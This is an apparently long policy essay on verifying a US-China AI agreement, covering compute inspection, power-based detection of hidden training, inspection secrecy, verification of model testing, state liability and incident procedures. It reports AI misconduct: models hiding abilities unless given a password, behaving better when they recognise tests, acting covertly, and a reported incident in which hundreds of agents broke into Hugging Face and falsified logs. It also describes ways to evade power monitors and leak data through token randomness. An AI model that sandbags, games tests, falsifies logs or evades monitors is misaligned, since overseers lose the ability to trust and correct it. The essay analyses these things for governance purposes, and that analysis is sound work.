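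At the end of the month, the inspectors choose some records at random. The operator sends the full records to a separate checking centre, which starts from one snapshot, repeats the work and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. A small mismatch may be innocent, because chips working in parallel can round numbers differently each time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that removes this variation, supposedly with little loss of speed.

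Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction $f$ of the records are false and the inspectors check $k$ of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues point out that if an operator falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching the operator, regardless of the total number of records.

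A data centre with 100,000 H100s would produce 720,000 records in a 30-day month if each record covered one hour of work by 100 chips. A secret run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would take about 556,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to falsify about 5,560 records, or 0.77 percent of them. A secret run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would require only about 56 false records.

| Share of work re-run | Records checked | Chance of catching a $10^{24}$ run | Chance of catching a $10^{22}$ run |
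|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72 | 43% | 0.6% |
| 0.05% | 360 | 94% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 720 | 99.6% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 7,200 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 5% | 36,000 | over 99.9% | 94% |

A checking centre with only 100 chips could re-run 720 records in the month and would almost certainly expose the larger run. Even the 43 percent chance in the top row is higher than deterrence requires in Gan's example, provided the result comes in time. The centre would need 5,000 chips to catch the smaller run with 94 percent probability, so sampling takes far more chips to enforce a low ceiling than a high one.

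The calculation assumes that secret work always leaves a false record. But an operator could report a job truthfully while using spare capacity on the same chips to run something else. Inspectors who re-ran the reported job would get the right answer and miss the other work. An operator could also falsely declare that chips were idle, which would leave nothing to re-run. Inspectors therefore need a separate measurement of how hard the chips were working.

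Each side could collect evidence of the other's computing from inside the chips, from the network or from the power supply. A chip can sign a record of the code it ran, which engineers call attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that attestation could eventually give the most complete view, but it raises the same doubts about suppliers and older chips as a chip licence does. Devices on the network cables can copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Power meters reveal less, but inspectors can clamp them onto an existing cable and needn't trust anything the operator controls.

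### What the tests have found

Most recent experiments measure power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of recording, their software could distinguish between training a model, running one, and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the model's weights.

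Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. Their improved detector caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, without having seen that disguise before. The fourth disguise changed only a small part of the model and mixed the updates with ordinary work. The detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip itself. All four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. An earlier study that relied on the chip's own sensors caught its hardest case only 43 percent of the time, and an operator can forge those readings.

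A detector trained to recognize particular ways of disguising hidden training may miss a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests a monitor built only from recordings of permitted work on an H200, which flags anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

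The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a simple test. Inspectors would have to control the chips while they made the recording, so they would need much closer access at the start than later.

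A single meter on a data centre's power supply may be able to detect AI training without a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Thousands of chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Software that tracked this rhythm as it drifted detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second.

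An operator could disguise the rhythm of training by varying the amount of work between updates. The strongest version of this disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. But training runs last for days or months, and after one day the software had flagged 87 percent of them. In a small real training run, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 percent. A government that expected a decisive lead might well accept that increase. Some innocent work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm, so an alarm from the meter would justify a closer look but would not prove a violation. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre.

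The same three researchers got a more discouraging result when they studied how much computing had taken place rather than what kind. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), they measured the energy an Nvidia A100 uses per operation and found that it varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. An operator can therefore do its declared work in a way that uses less energy, then use the energy saved for secret work. Even when the verifier knew the number format of the declared work, the researchers could hide extra computing equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity without using suspicious amounts of energy. In the worst case they calculated, the hidden amount could reach 116 percent, because secret work in a simpler format runs faster.

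Re-running the declared work reduces the worst-case share of hidden computing to 34 percent, and further assumptions about the secret work and the chip's background power use reduce it to 5.9 percent. But both figures require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a usable way to check from outside. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the result to a whole data centre. If 5.9 percent applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about four days. A power meter is more useful for detecting that training is under way than for proving that a site has stayed within its quota.

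### The secrets that inspection exposes

Even if every verification method worked, a government might refuse to allow its use. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states pay for arms races when they could agree on the same balance of power more cheaply. They argue that the transparency needed to show that each side is complying can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit. If one government needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, they can't make a deal, even if both would benefit from one.

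Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover of the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, while one who sees a missile learns something about it but can't take it home. Records of a data centre's work might also reveal training methods worth billions of dollars, or which jobs belong to an intelligence agency. Even a list of sites would help a rival choose targets for an attack.

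In Gan's example, a small leak of secrets would be enough to prevent an agreement. After paying for the necessary monitoring, each country is 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than it would be in a race. If inspections exposed secrets and the loss to either country exceeded 0.64, that country would refuse to sign. The more advanced country probably has more to lose, so the United States might be the more reluctant of the two to open its data centres.

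Cryptography could ease the problem, because it can sometimes let a developer prove compliance while keeping its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below the ceiling without showing anyone the model, the data or the code.

In practice the calculations are still far too slow, though they will get faster. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly. Another group that year took 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. A frontier model is many thousands of times larger and takes a huge number of training steps. Such proofs also cover only the work that the operator chooses to prove.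 Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that an operator can pass some proofs of inference with a superficial imitation of the model that takes little compute.

The hashed log and the checking centre offer a compromise that exposes less. The inspectors see only hashes, and the centre examines the secret data and reports only a yes or no. This eases much of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, but only for declared sites. No proof can cover a building whose existence the owner denies. To show that a tunnel at a military base contains no AI chips, a government has to let someone look inside and see whatever else it keeps there. The trade-off is therefore most severe for hidden capacity, which is also the hardest to find by other means.

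### Who would trust the checking machine

The checking centre would hold both countries' most valuable secrets, so each would worry about who built it. The American government would fear that a Chinese-made machine might leak its companies' models, and the Chinese government would fear that an American-made machine might approve a false record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order".

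Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The host had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that its results were genuine. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never used them.

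Buying the machine from a neutral country wouldn't remove the risk of hidden flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, so they try to avoid relying on a jointly trusted processor. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passed through and send only the hashes to the inspectors. Each country would supply some parts and monitor the other's.

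Both sides monitor the data using optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two. A splitter on the line to the inspectors lets the operator see every bit they receive and confirm that it consists only of hashes. Other splitters let the inspectors check that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither country can choose the result. Each government must therefore trust its own equipment and the physics of light, but not the other's processors.

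The same idea could work for re-running records. The centre could use the operator's own type of chip, even if the inspectors didn't trust it, as long as they controlled everything going in and out. That seems more realistic than expecting American and Chinese engineers to certify each other's chips, though they would still have to agree that the building had no other way to send a signal, such as a hidden radio.

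An operator could also smuggle out the results of secret work by hiding information in the small random variations of a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with checks in place, each token (a word or part of a word) could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, all busy answering users, could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

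### What governments could check now

Governments could already verify a good deal with little new technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could also confirm that chips were switched off, which is much easier than finding out what a working chip is doing. A complete shutdown would therefore be easier to verify than a limit that allowed normal business to continue. Outside the declared sites, governments could combine satellite images with data on customs, large payments and electricity, as Wasil and colleagues suggest.

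Each side could also learn about the other's computing from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, and the three closest to ready are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. A frontier project needs many skilled workers, and any of them might reveal it. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten the others, which would probably be easier for the Chinese government than for the US government. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project would also need fewer people.

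A limit on the connections between groups of chips might be available fairly soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links within the group but very slow links to the rest of the world. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, which has to exchange far more. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would do less to prevent a training run small enough for one group to complete alone.

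Network monitors, reliable power sensors, checking centres and secure attestation all need further development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found plausible answers to every difficulty it identified, but warned that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had built them and tested them against attack. Inspectors can often make up for missing technology with closer access to the machines and the code, so the methods that are ready first expose the most secrets. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would therefore have to accept more intrusion than one that could wait for better equipment.

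No known method can show that a state has destroyed every copy of a model or that its researchers have stopped thinking about better algorithms, and none can reliably find a few hundred chips hidden in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards, which people own in far greater numbers and no one proposes to track individually. An agreement would be safest if none of these could produce a dangerous model while it was in force. Whether they could depends on how fast algorithms improve and can't be settled by inspection.

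## What can be verified about model testing, and who answers for a company's breach

A testing agreement applies to models that companies want people to use, so it doesn't depend on finding every chip. The US and China will each know when the other's companies, such as Google and Alibaba, release a model. But the tests take place inside private companies, and satellites can't show whether they were done well, so each government has to believe the other's account.

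Suppose a Chinese company tests a model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, reports nothing alarming and releases it. Washington would have to satisfy itself on five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Best evidence | What nobody can prove |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the test | A hashed log that inspectors can partly re-run | That it didn't run the test many times and keep the best result |
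| It tested the model it released | Matching hashes of the weights | That the tools and filters around the model are the same |
| It tried hard enough | Testers from the other side, with time and computing power | That nobody could have got more out of the model |
| It reported the result truthfully | The model's answers, kept in the log | How to count an ambiguous answer |
| It acted on the result | Outsiders who buy access and try the model | What the company does with the model internally |

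### Whether the company released the model it tested

Confirming that a released model has the same weights as the tested one is the easiest check. The company gives the other side a hash of the weights on the day of the test. If it later publishes the weights, as many Chinese developers do, anyone can download them and compare the hashes. Leading American developers mostly keep their weights on their own servers, so checking them would require attestation from the chips that run the model. Washington would therefore have to grant more access than it needed in return.

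Companies have tested one version of a model and released another even without a treaty to evade. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released came 32nd. Comparing hashes of the two versions would have immediately shown that they were different.

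A hash does not record the tools a model can use, the filters that block dangerous answers or the time it has to reason. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI tested the public version the following April and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools or a different selection of problems, and the public model also differed slightly from the one OpenAI had tested. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, but in a testing agreement it could determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

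Developers also keep updating models after release. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the two states can tell that a model is different but not whether the difference matters. They could agree to retest only models that have had a lot of extra training, but a little can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful request. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can retrain it this way without telling the company.

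### How much a clean result proves

Re-running part of a log can confirm that a test happened, but a developer could repeat a test until its model passed. If a model would fail four times out of five, a developer that ran the test ten times would have a $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89 percent, chance of getting at least one pass. The agreement would have to require developers to declare every run before it began, and inspectors would have to watch for undeclared practice runs elsewhere.

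Even an honest test can miss rare behaviour. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of dangerous behaviour is below about 0.3 percent. Ten million conversations could therefore still include about 30,000 dangerous ones.

Testers' effort is harder to verify because a low score can result from a weak model or from weak testing. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. That is encouraging, but testers would need permission to retrain the model, and a company is unlikely to give a rival government's experts that much access.

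A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That model is now old, and newer ones are probably better at this.

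There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained o3 to stop acting covertly, for example by lying about its work. Covert behaviour fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also said more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself reduced the covert behaviour. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the measured one. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from one automated test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to those suspicions, the model sometimes behaved worse.

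Suppressing that activity is a promising check, but the tester needs access to the model's internals. The alternative is watching the model in real use. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory test, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring cars on the road. The equivalent for a chatbot would be reading a sample of its users' conversations, which neither government would want the other's inspectors to do.

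Compute is easier to verify because a chip performs the same number of operations whether or not someone is watching, and both sides can agree on how to count them.

### What testers would learn from each other

Letting the other side's experts test the model themselves would give the strongest evidence of effort. American and British government testers jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before Anthropic released it. Between rivals, each team could keep its questions secret and give the developer only a hash of them beforehand, so the developer couldn't train the model on the answers.

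But a good test question about building a weapon reveals part of the answer, and a list of questions shows what a government fears. A June 2026 executive order set up tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the benchmark is classified because publishing its thresholds could reveal how the United States attacks and defends networks. An agreement on testing for hacking abilities would need to specify those secret thresholds.

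Testing for risks from weapons of mass destruction might be a better place to start, as Asia Society suggests, since neither country wants third parties to have these weapons. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The two governments could compare results from such tests without exchanging the questions, though each would then have to trust the other's testers.

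That trust is scarce. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal tester of AI, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards. The American models it chose for comparison complied with 8 percent. A Chinese official could object to the choice of method or models, and CAISI works for a government that competes with China's. Asia Society calls some American assessments of Chinese models politicised. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, so outsiders now have less to check.

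MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes having a neutral technical body write the standards and authorised auditors certify models against them. The United States could then require cloud companies and sites such as GitHub to host only certified foreign models. The advantage is that each state enforces the rule in its own market without anyone's permission. The rule wouldn't cover a model that a company never releases.

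The two states can more easily check whether a test result was acted on if they decide beforehand what each result requires. A framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety consultancy Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. A green model is safe to publish in full, a yellow one needs a staged or restricted release, and a red one stays unreleased until a review. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a red model's weights, but not whether its own engineers are using the model.

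### A government's promise and a company's conduct

The two governments would sign the agreement, but private companies would do most of the testing. If a company skips a test, its government hasn't necessarily violated the agreement.

Under the International Law Commission's articles, which also govern countermeasures, a state answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It does not answer for a company merely because the company is based there, or even because the state owns it. The standard for control is high. In Nicaragua v. United States, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras but had not controlled the particular operations in which they committed abuses, so it did not attribute those abuses to the United States.

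By that standard, most accusations against companies would not make the state responsible. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by collecting their answers. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Even if it is true, the government's awareness of the copying would not show that it directed the firms to do it.

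Awareness does matter to a different duty, which lawyers call due diligence. A state must take reasonable care that private parties on its territory don't injure other states. The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set controls on the plant. In a 2011 opinion on companies that mine the deep seabed, an international tribunal said that a state sponsoring such a company must have suitable laws and enforce them. A state that has done so isn't liable if the company still causes damage.

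Due diligence suits a testing agreement fairly well because it depends on what each government did, and much of that is public. The relevant questions are whether the government passed a law requiring tests, whether it funded anyone to check them, and whether it acted when it learned of a lapse. But states disagree about whether a general duty of this kind binds them in cyberspace, so the agreement would have to state the duty.

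The agreement could also make each government answer for its companies' conduct as if that conduct were its own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, does this for private activities in space and requires governments to authorise and supervise them. Copying that rule would end arguments about whether a government controlled a company. It would also make a government liable for company mistakes that the government had tried to prevent, so a cautious government would sign only if it had real power over its companies.

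### What each government can compel

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary on the planned US-China incident channel, Lee and Hedlin mainly argue that neither government currently receives the information it would need to report on its own companies. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress.

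Some states have filled part of the gap. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Under California's narrow definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. The reports go to a state office, which has no role in talks with Beijing.

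The main federal instrument is the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised independent audits and safeguards to keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Under the December follow-up, the companies are also to announce by the end of the year how they will monitor their models' behaviour, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January, CNA reports. These commitments are useful, but the accord neither requires anyone to report to a regulator nor sets a deadline for reporting incidents. Lee and Hedlin want an industry body or a government agency to choose and pay the auditors, because an auditor hired by the company has a reason to be lenient.

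The June order is also voluntary, encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary as well. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. If it spent the entire budget on testing the 59 notable models American developers released in 2025, it would have roughly $250,000 per model.

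Washington does have one coercive power, export-control law. In 2026 it used that law to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and MacCarthy describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The government can therefore block a release more easily than it can determine whether the release should be blocked. This power may be enough to punish a company for skipping a test, but not to show Beijing that the company ran one properly.

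A testing agreement that a president signed without Congress might also not bind the companies. In 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row. President Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that neither the judgment nor his order was enforceable domestic law without legislation. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. The United States was still in breach, because a country can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

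China has more legal power over its companies. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, recently began requiring safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. But the binding rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. A newer framework covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. No rule gives independent evaluators a continuing presence inside a laboratory.

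Beijing's weakness is expertise. Oversight is split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Lee and Hedlin say many of the best technical people work at private institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that China's network of safety institutes did not appear designed to test frontier models itself. Chinese laboratories are also "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

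To keep a promise to test models, the United States would therefore depend largely on companies' goodwill, while China would depend on officials who may not know what to ask for. China could probably fix its problem faster because it can create an agency by decree, but Americans would find that agency's reports harder to believe.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not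 work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

Hugging Face is an American company, so no border was crossed. But Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and in October a security group reported that agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent admitted some "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations but denied deliberate targeting. Suppose the July agents had instead broken into a Chinese platform while a testing agreement was in force.

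Whether that violated the agreement would depend on the wording. The intrusion would not breach a duty to test models before release, because it resulted from OpenAI's testing. If the agreement also required developers to keep models contained during tests, the intrusion would be a breach even though nobody intended it. If it required only reasonable precautions, Beijing would have to show that Washington or OpenAI had been careless.

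The intrusion would not ordinarily count as an act of the United States. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so lawyers would ask who ran it, and OpenAI ran these agents for its own purposes. If the National Security Agency had been evaluating the model under the June order, the intrusion would have been an act of the United States, because a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions. Governments that take over testing to make it more trustworthy therefore also become responsible for accidents during the tests.

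The remaining question is whether Washington showed diligence. In early July it might have argued that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in an attack. After the Hugging Face case it could no longer say so, and a second intrusion of the same kind would look like negligence unless Washington had first tightened containment. Its defence would be weak if it had only a voluntary accord and no federal reporting duty. I would classify the first intrusion as an accident and a second as a failure of diligence, but Beijing might respond before anyone had classified it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

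### Notice and cure

Commercial contracts often handle lapses with a notice-and-cure clause, which gives the party at fault a fixed time to put things right before the other may impose a penalty. An AI agreement could use the same method for intrusions and badly run tests:

1. The injured state sends a notice with the time, the damage and enough technical detail for the other side to trace the system responsible.
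2. Within 24 hours the other state acknowledges the notice, without admitting anything, and orders its companies to preserve their logs.
3. Within five days it reports who ran the system, whether any government body took part and what data the system took. If the system is still active, it must stop it as soon as it finds it.
4. Within 30 days the company fixes the fault, deletes the data and repeats the test with observers from the injured state.
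5. The injured state closes the case or explains what is still wrong. If the fault remains, the agreed penalties apply.

If Hugging Face's disclosure had served as the notice, the 24-hour deadline for acknowledging it would have passed on 17 July, three days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. The five-day report would have been due on 21 July, the day after OpenAI recognised them. The acknowledgement therefore can't depend on knowing whose agents were involved, and governments would need to require companies to check their own systems when a notice arrives.

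A state could use the cure period, the time allowed to fix a breach, to finish what it was doing. A secret training run should get no cure period because the delay would be too harmful. Publishing a dangerous model's weights should not get one either, because nobody can recall them. Cure periods are better suited to late reports, incomplete tests and intrusions that have stopped.

Repeated lapses are harder to deal with. Suppose the agreement forgives the first two discovered lapses and punishes the third, and that each lapse has a 32 percent chance of discovery, the chance that was enough to deter a breakout in Gan's example. A state that kept breaking the rule would commit an average of about nine violations (3/0.32) before it was penalized, compared with about three if the first discovery brought a penalty. The penalty would have to be roughly three times as large to deter equally well.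 Forgiving one lapse of each kind seems better. To encourage honesty, the agreement could also forgive any lapse that a government reports within a few days of learning about it and before the other side complains.

The accuser can also abuse the procedure by sending repeated notices to learn how the other side's companies work. A yearly quota on notices would help, much as New START limited each side to 18 inspections a year. The accused, for its part, might not answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes earlier crises in which calls on US-China hotlines went unanswered, and Kendra Schaefer suggests in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing might withhold information after a major incident, as it did with COVID-19. The agreement should therefore end the cure period if no acknowledgement arrives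 in time. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope. Officials would then at least know whom to call.

The most worrying abuse is a deliberate attack that a government passes off as a company's accident. A military unit could run its agents from a company's servers, apologise when the victim noticed and keep a copy of the data. Because the July agents falsified their logs, the record has to come from network equipment that agents can't reach. Even then, the victim would be relying on equipment in the other country. It could also consider whether the other government let observers see the repeated test, and whether the stolen data later turned up in official hands. If the data did, the government might become responsible for the theft by adopting it. The ICJ applied this reasoning to Iran in 1980, because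 Iran's leaders had endorsed the seizure of the American embassy.

Both governments also break into each other's networks on purpose and don't intend to stop. If Washington promptly reported every accidental intrusion, Beijing would conclude that the unreported ones were deliberate. American intelligence agencies might then ask Washington to leave some accidents unreported, so that Beijing couldn't tell which intrusions were deliberate.

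## When the evidence of a violation is disputed

A government may know that a foreign AI system broke into its network without knowing whether anyone meant it to. Many accusations under an AI agreement would begin this way, with suspicious evidence that the accused state denies is a violation. In *After Detection – What?*, Iklé (1961), an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, warned supporters of arms control that they were neglecting this stage. He argued that even an excellent inspection system will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*). A state that can't hide the evidence of its cheating can still dispute that evidence until the reaction comes too late.

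Suppose an American power meter at a declared Chinese data centre picks up the rhythm of AI training in a month when the operator reported only customer service. Washington has five steps to get through before it responds:

1. Detecting: it must rule out a faulty meter, or innocent work with a similar rhythm.
2. Attributing: it must find out who ran the job, and whether Beijing ordered it or merely failed to prevent it.
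3. Interpreting the text: it must decide whether the agreement forbids the job. Adapting an old model for a new customer might or might not count as training.
4. Judging significance: it must decide how much the job matters, since a run slightly over the limit may give China no real advantage.
5. Deciding to act: the president may believe the charge and still care more about the trade truce.

Beijing needs to win the argument at only one of these steps.

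American administrations have disagreed about how significant a violation must be to matter. According to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991), the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification good enough to allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating, while the Reagan administration insisted on strict compliance with every provision. O'Neill also sorted twelve American accusations against the Soviet Union. Six were mainly about facts, such as the size of underground nuclear tests, and two were about the meaning of words, such as how quickly a missile launcher must reload to count as "rapid". Two involved both kinds of doubt, and two fitted neither category. Better monitoring would have helped with at most about two-thirds of the accusations.

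### How far to believe an alarm

Even a fairly accurate monitor can be wrong about half the time when it raises an alarm, because honest periods usually far outnumber dishonest ones. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a state cheats in 5 percent of periods, monitoring catches 80 percent of the cheating, and 5 percent of honest periods also raise an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is then

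$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%.$$

Cutting the false alarms makes a large difference:

| In 1,000 periods | 5% of honest periods raise an alarm | 0.5% of honest periods raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 4.75 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 46% | 89% |

How sure someone should be of a violation after an alarm also depends on what they believed beforehand. With the less accurate monitor, a senator who thought China cheated in 30 percent of periods should be 87 percent sure that it cheated this time, while an ally who thought it cheated in 1 percent should be only 14 percent sure. O'Neill points out that two people who disagree like this can both be reasoning correctly.

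Gan's payoffs suggest how sure a government should be before it restarts development, although this goes beyond Gan's model, in which findings are always true. If the other side is cheating, restarting raises a state's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. If the other side is honest, restarting provokes a race and lowers the payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. Restarting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 1.5/1.9, or 79 percent. An alarm that is right 89 percent of the time would justify restarting, but one that is right 46 percent of the time would not. In the second case, a rival who understood this would know that a single alarm was not enough to make Washington restart, so the monitor could catch 80 percent of the cheating and still deter very little of it.

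An automatic penalty would solve that problem by removing the choice, but it would also punish honest states. If each period lasts a month and two honest states pause for 36 months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98 percent with the less accurate monitor and 30 percent with the better one. A race is worth 1.0 to each state. If every alarm led to a race, and any race were counted as though it had begun on the first day, the agreement would be worth about 1.04 to each state with the less accurate monitor and 2.05 with the better one, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Cheating would also become relatively more attractive, because honesty would no longer protect a state from the penalty.

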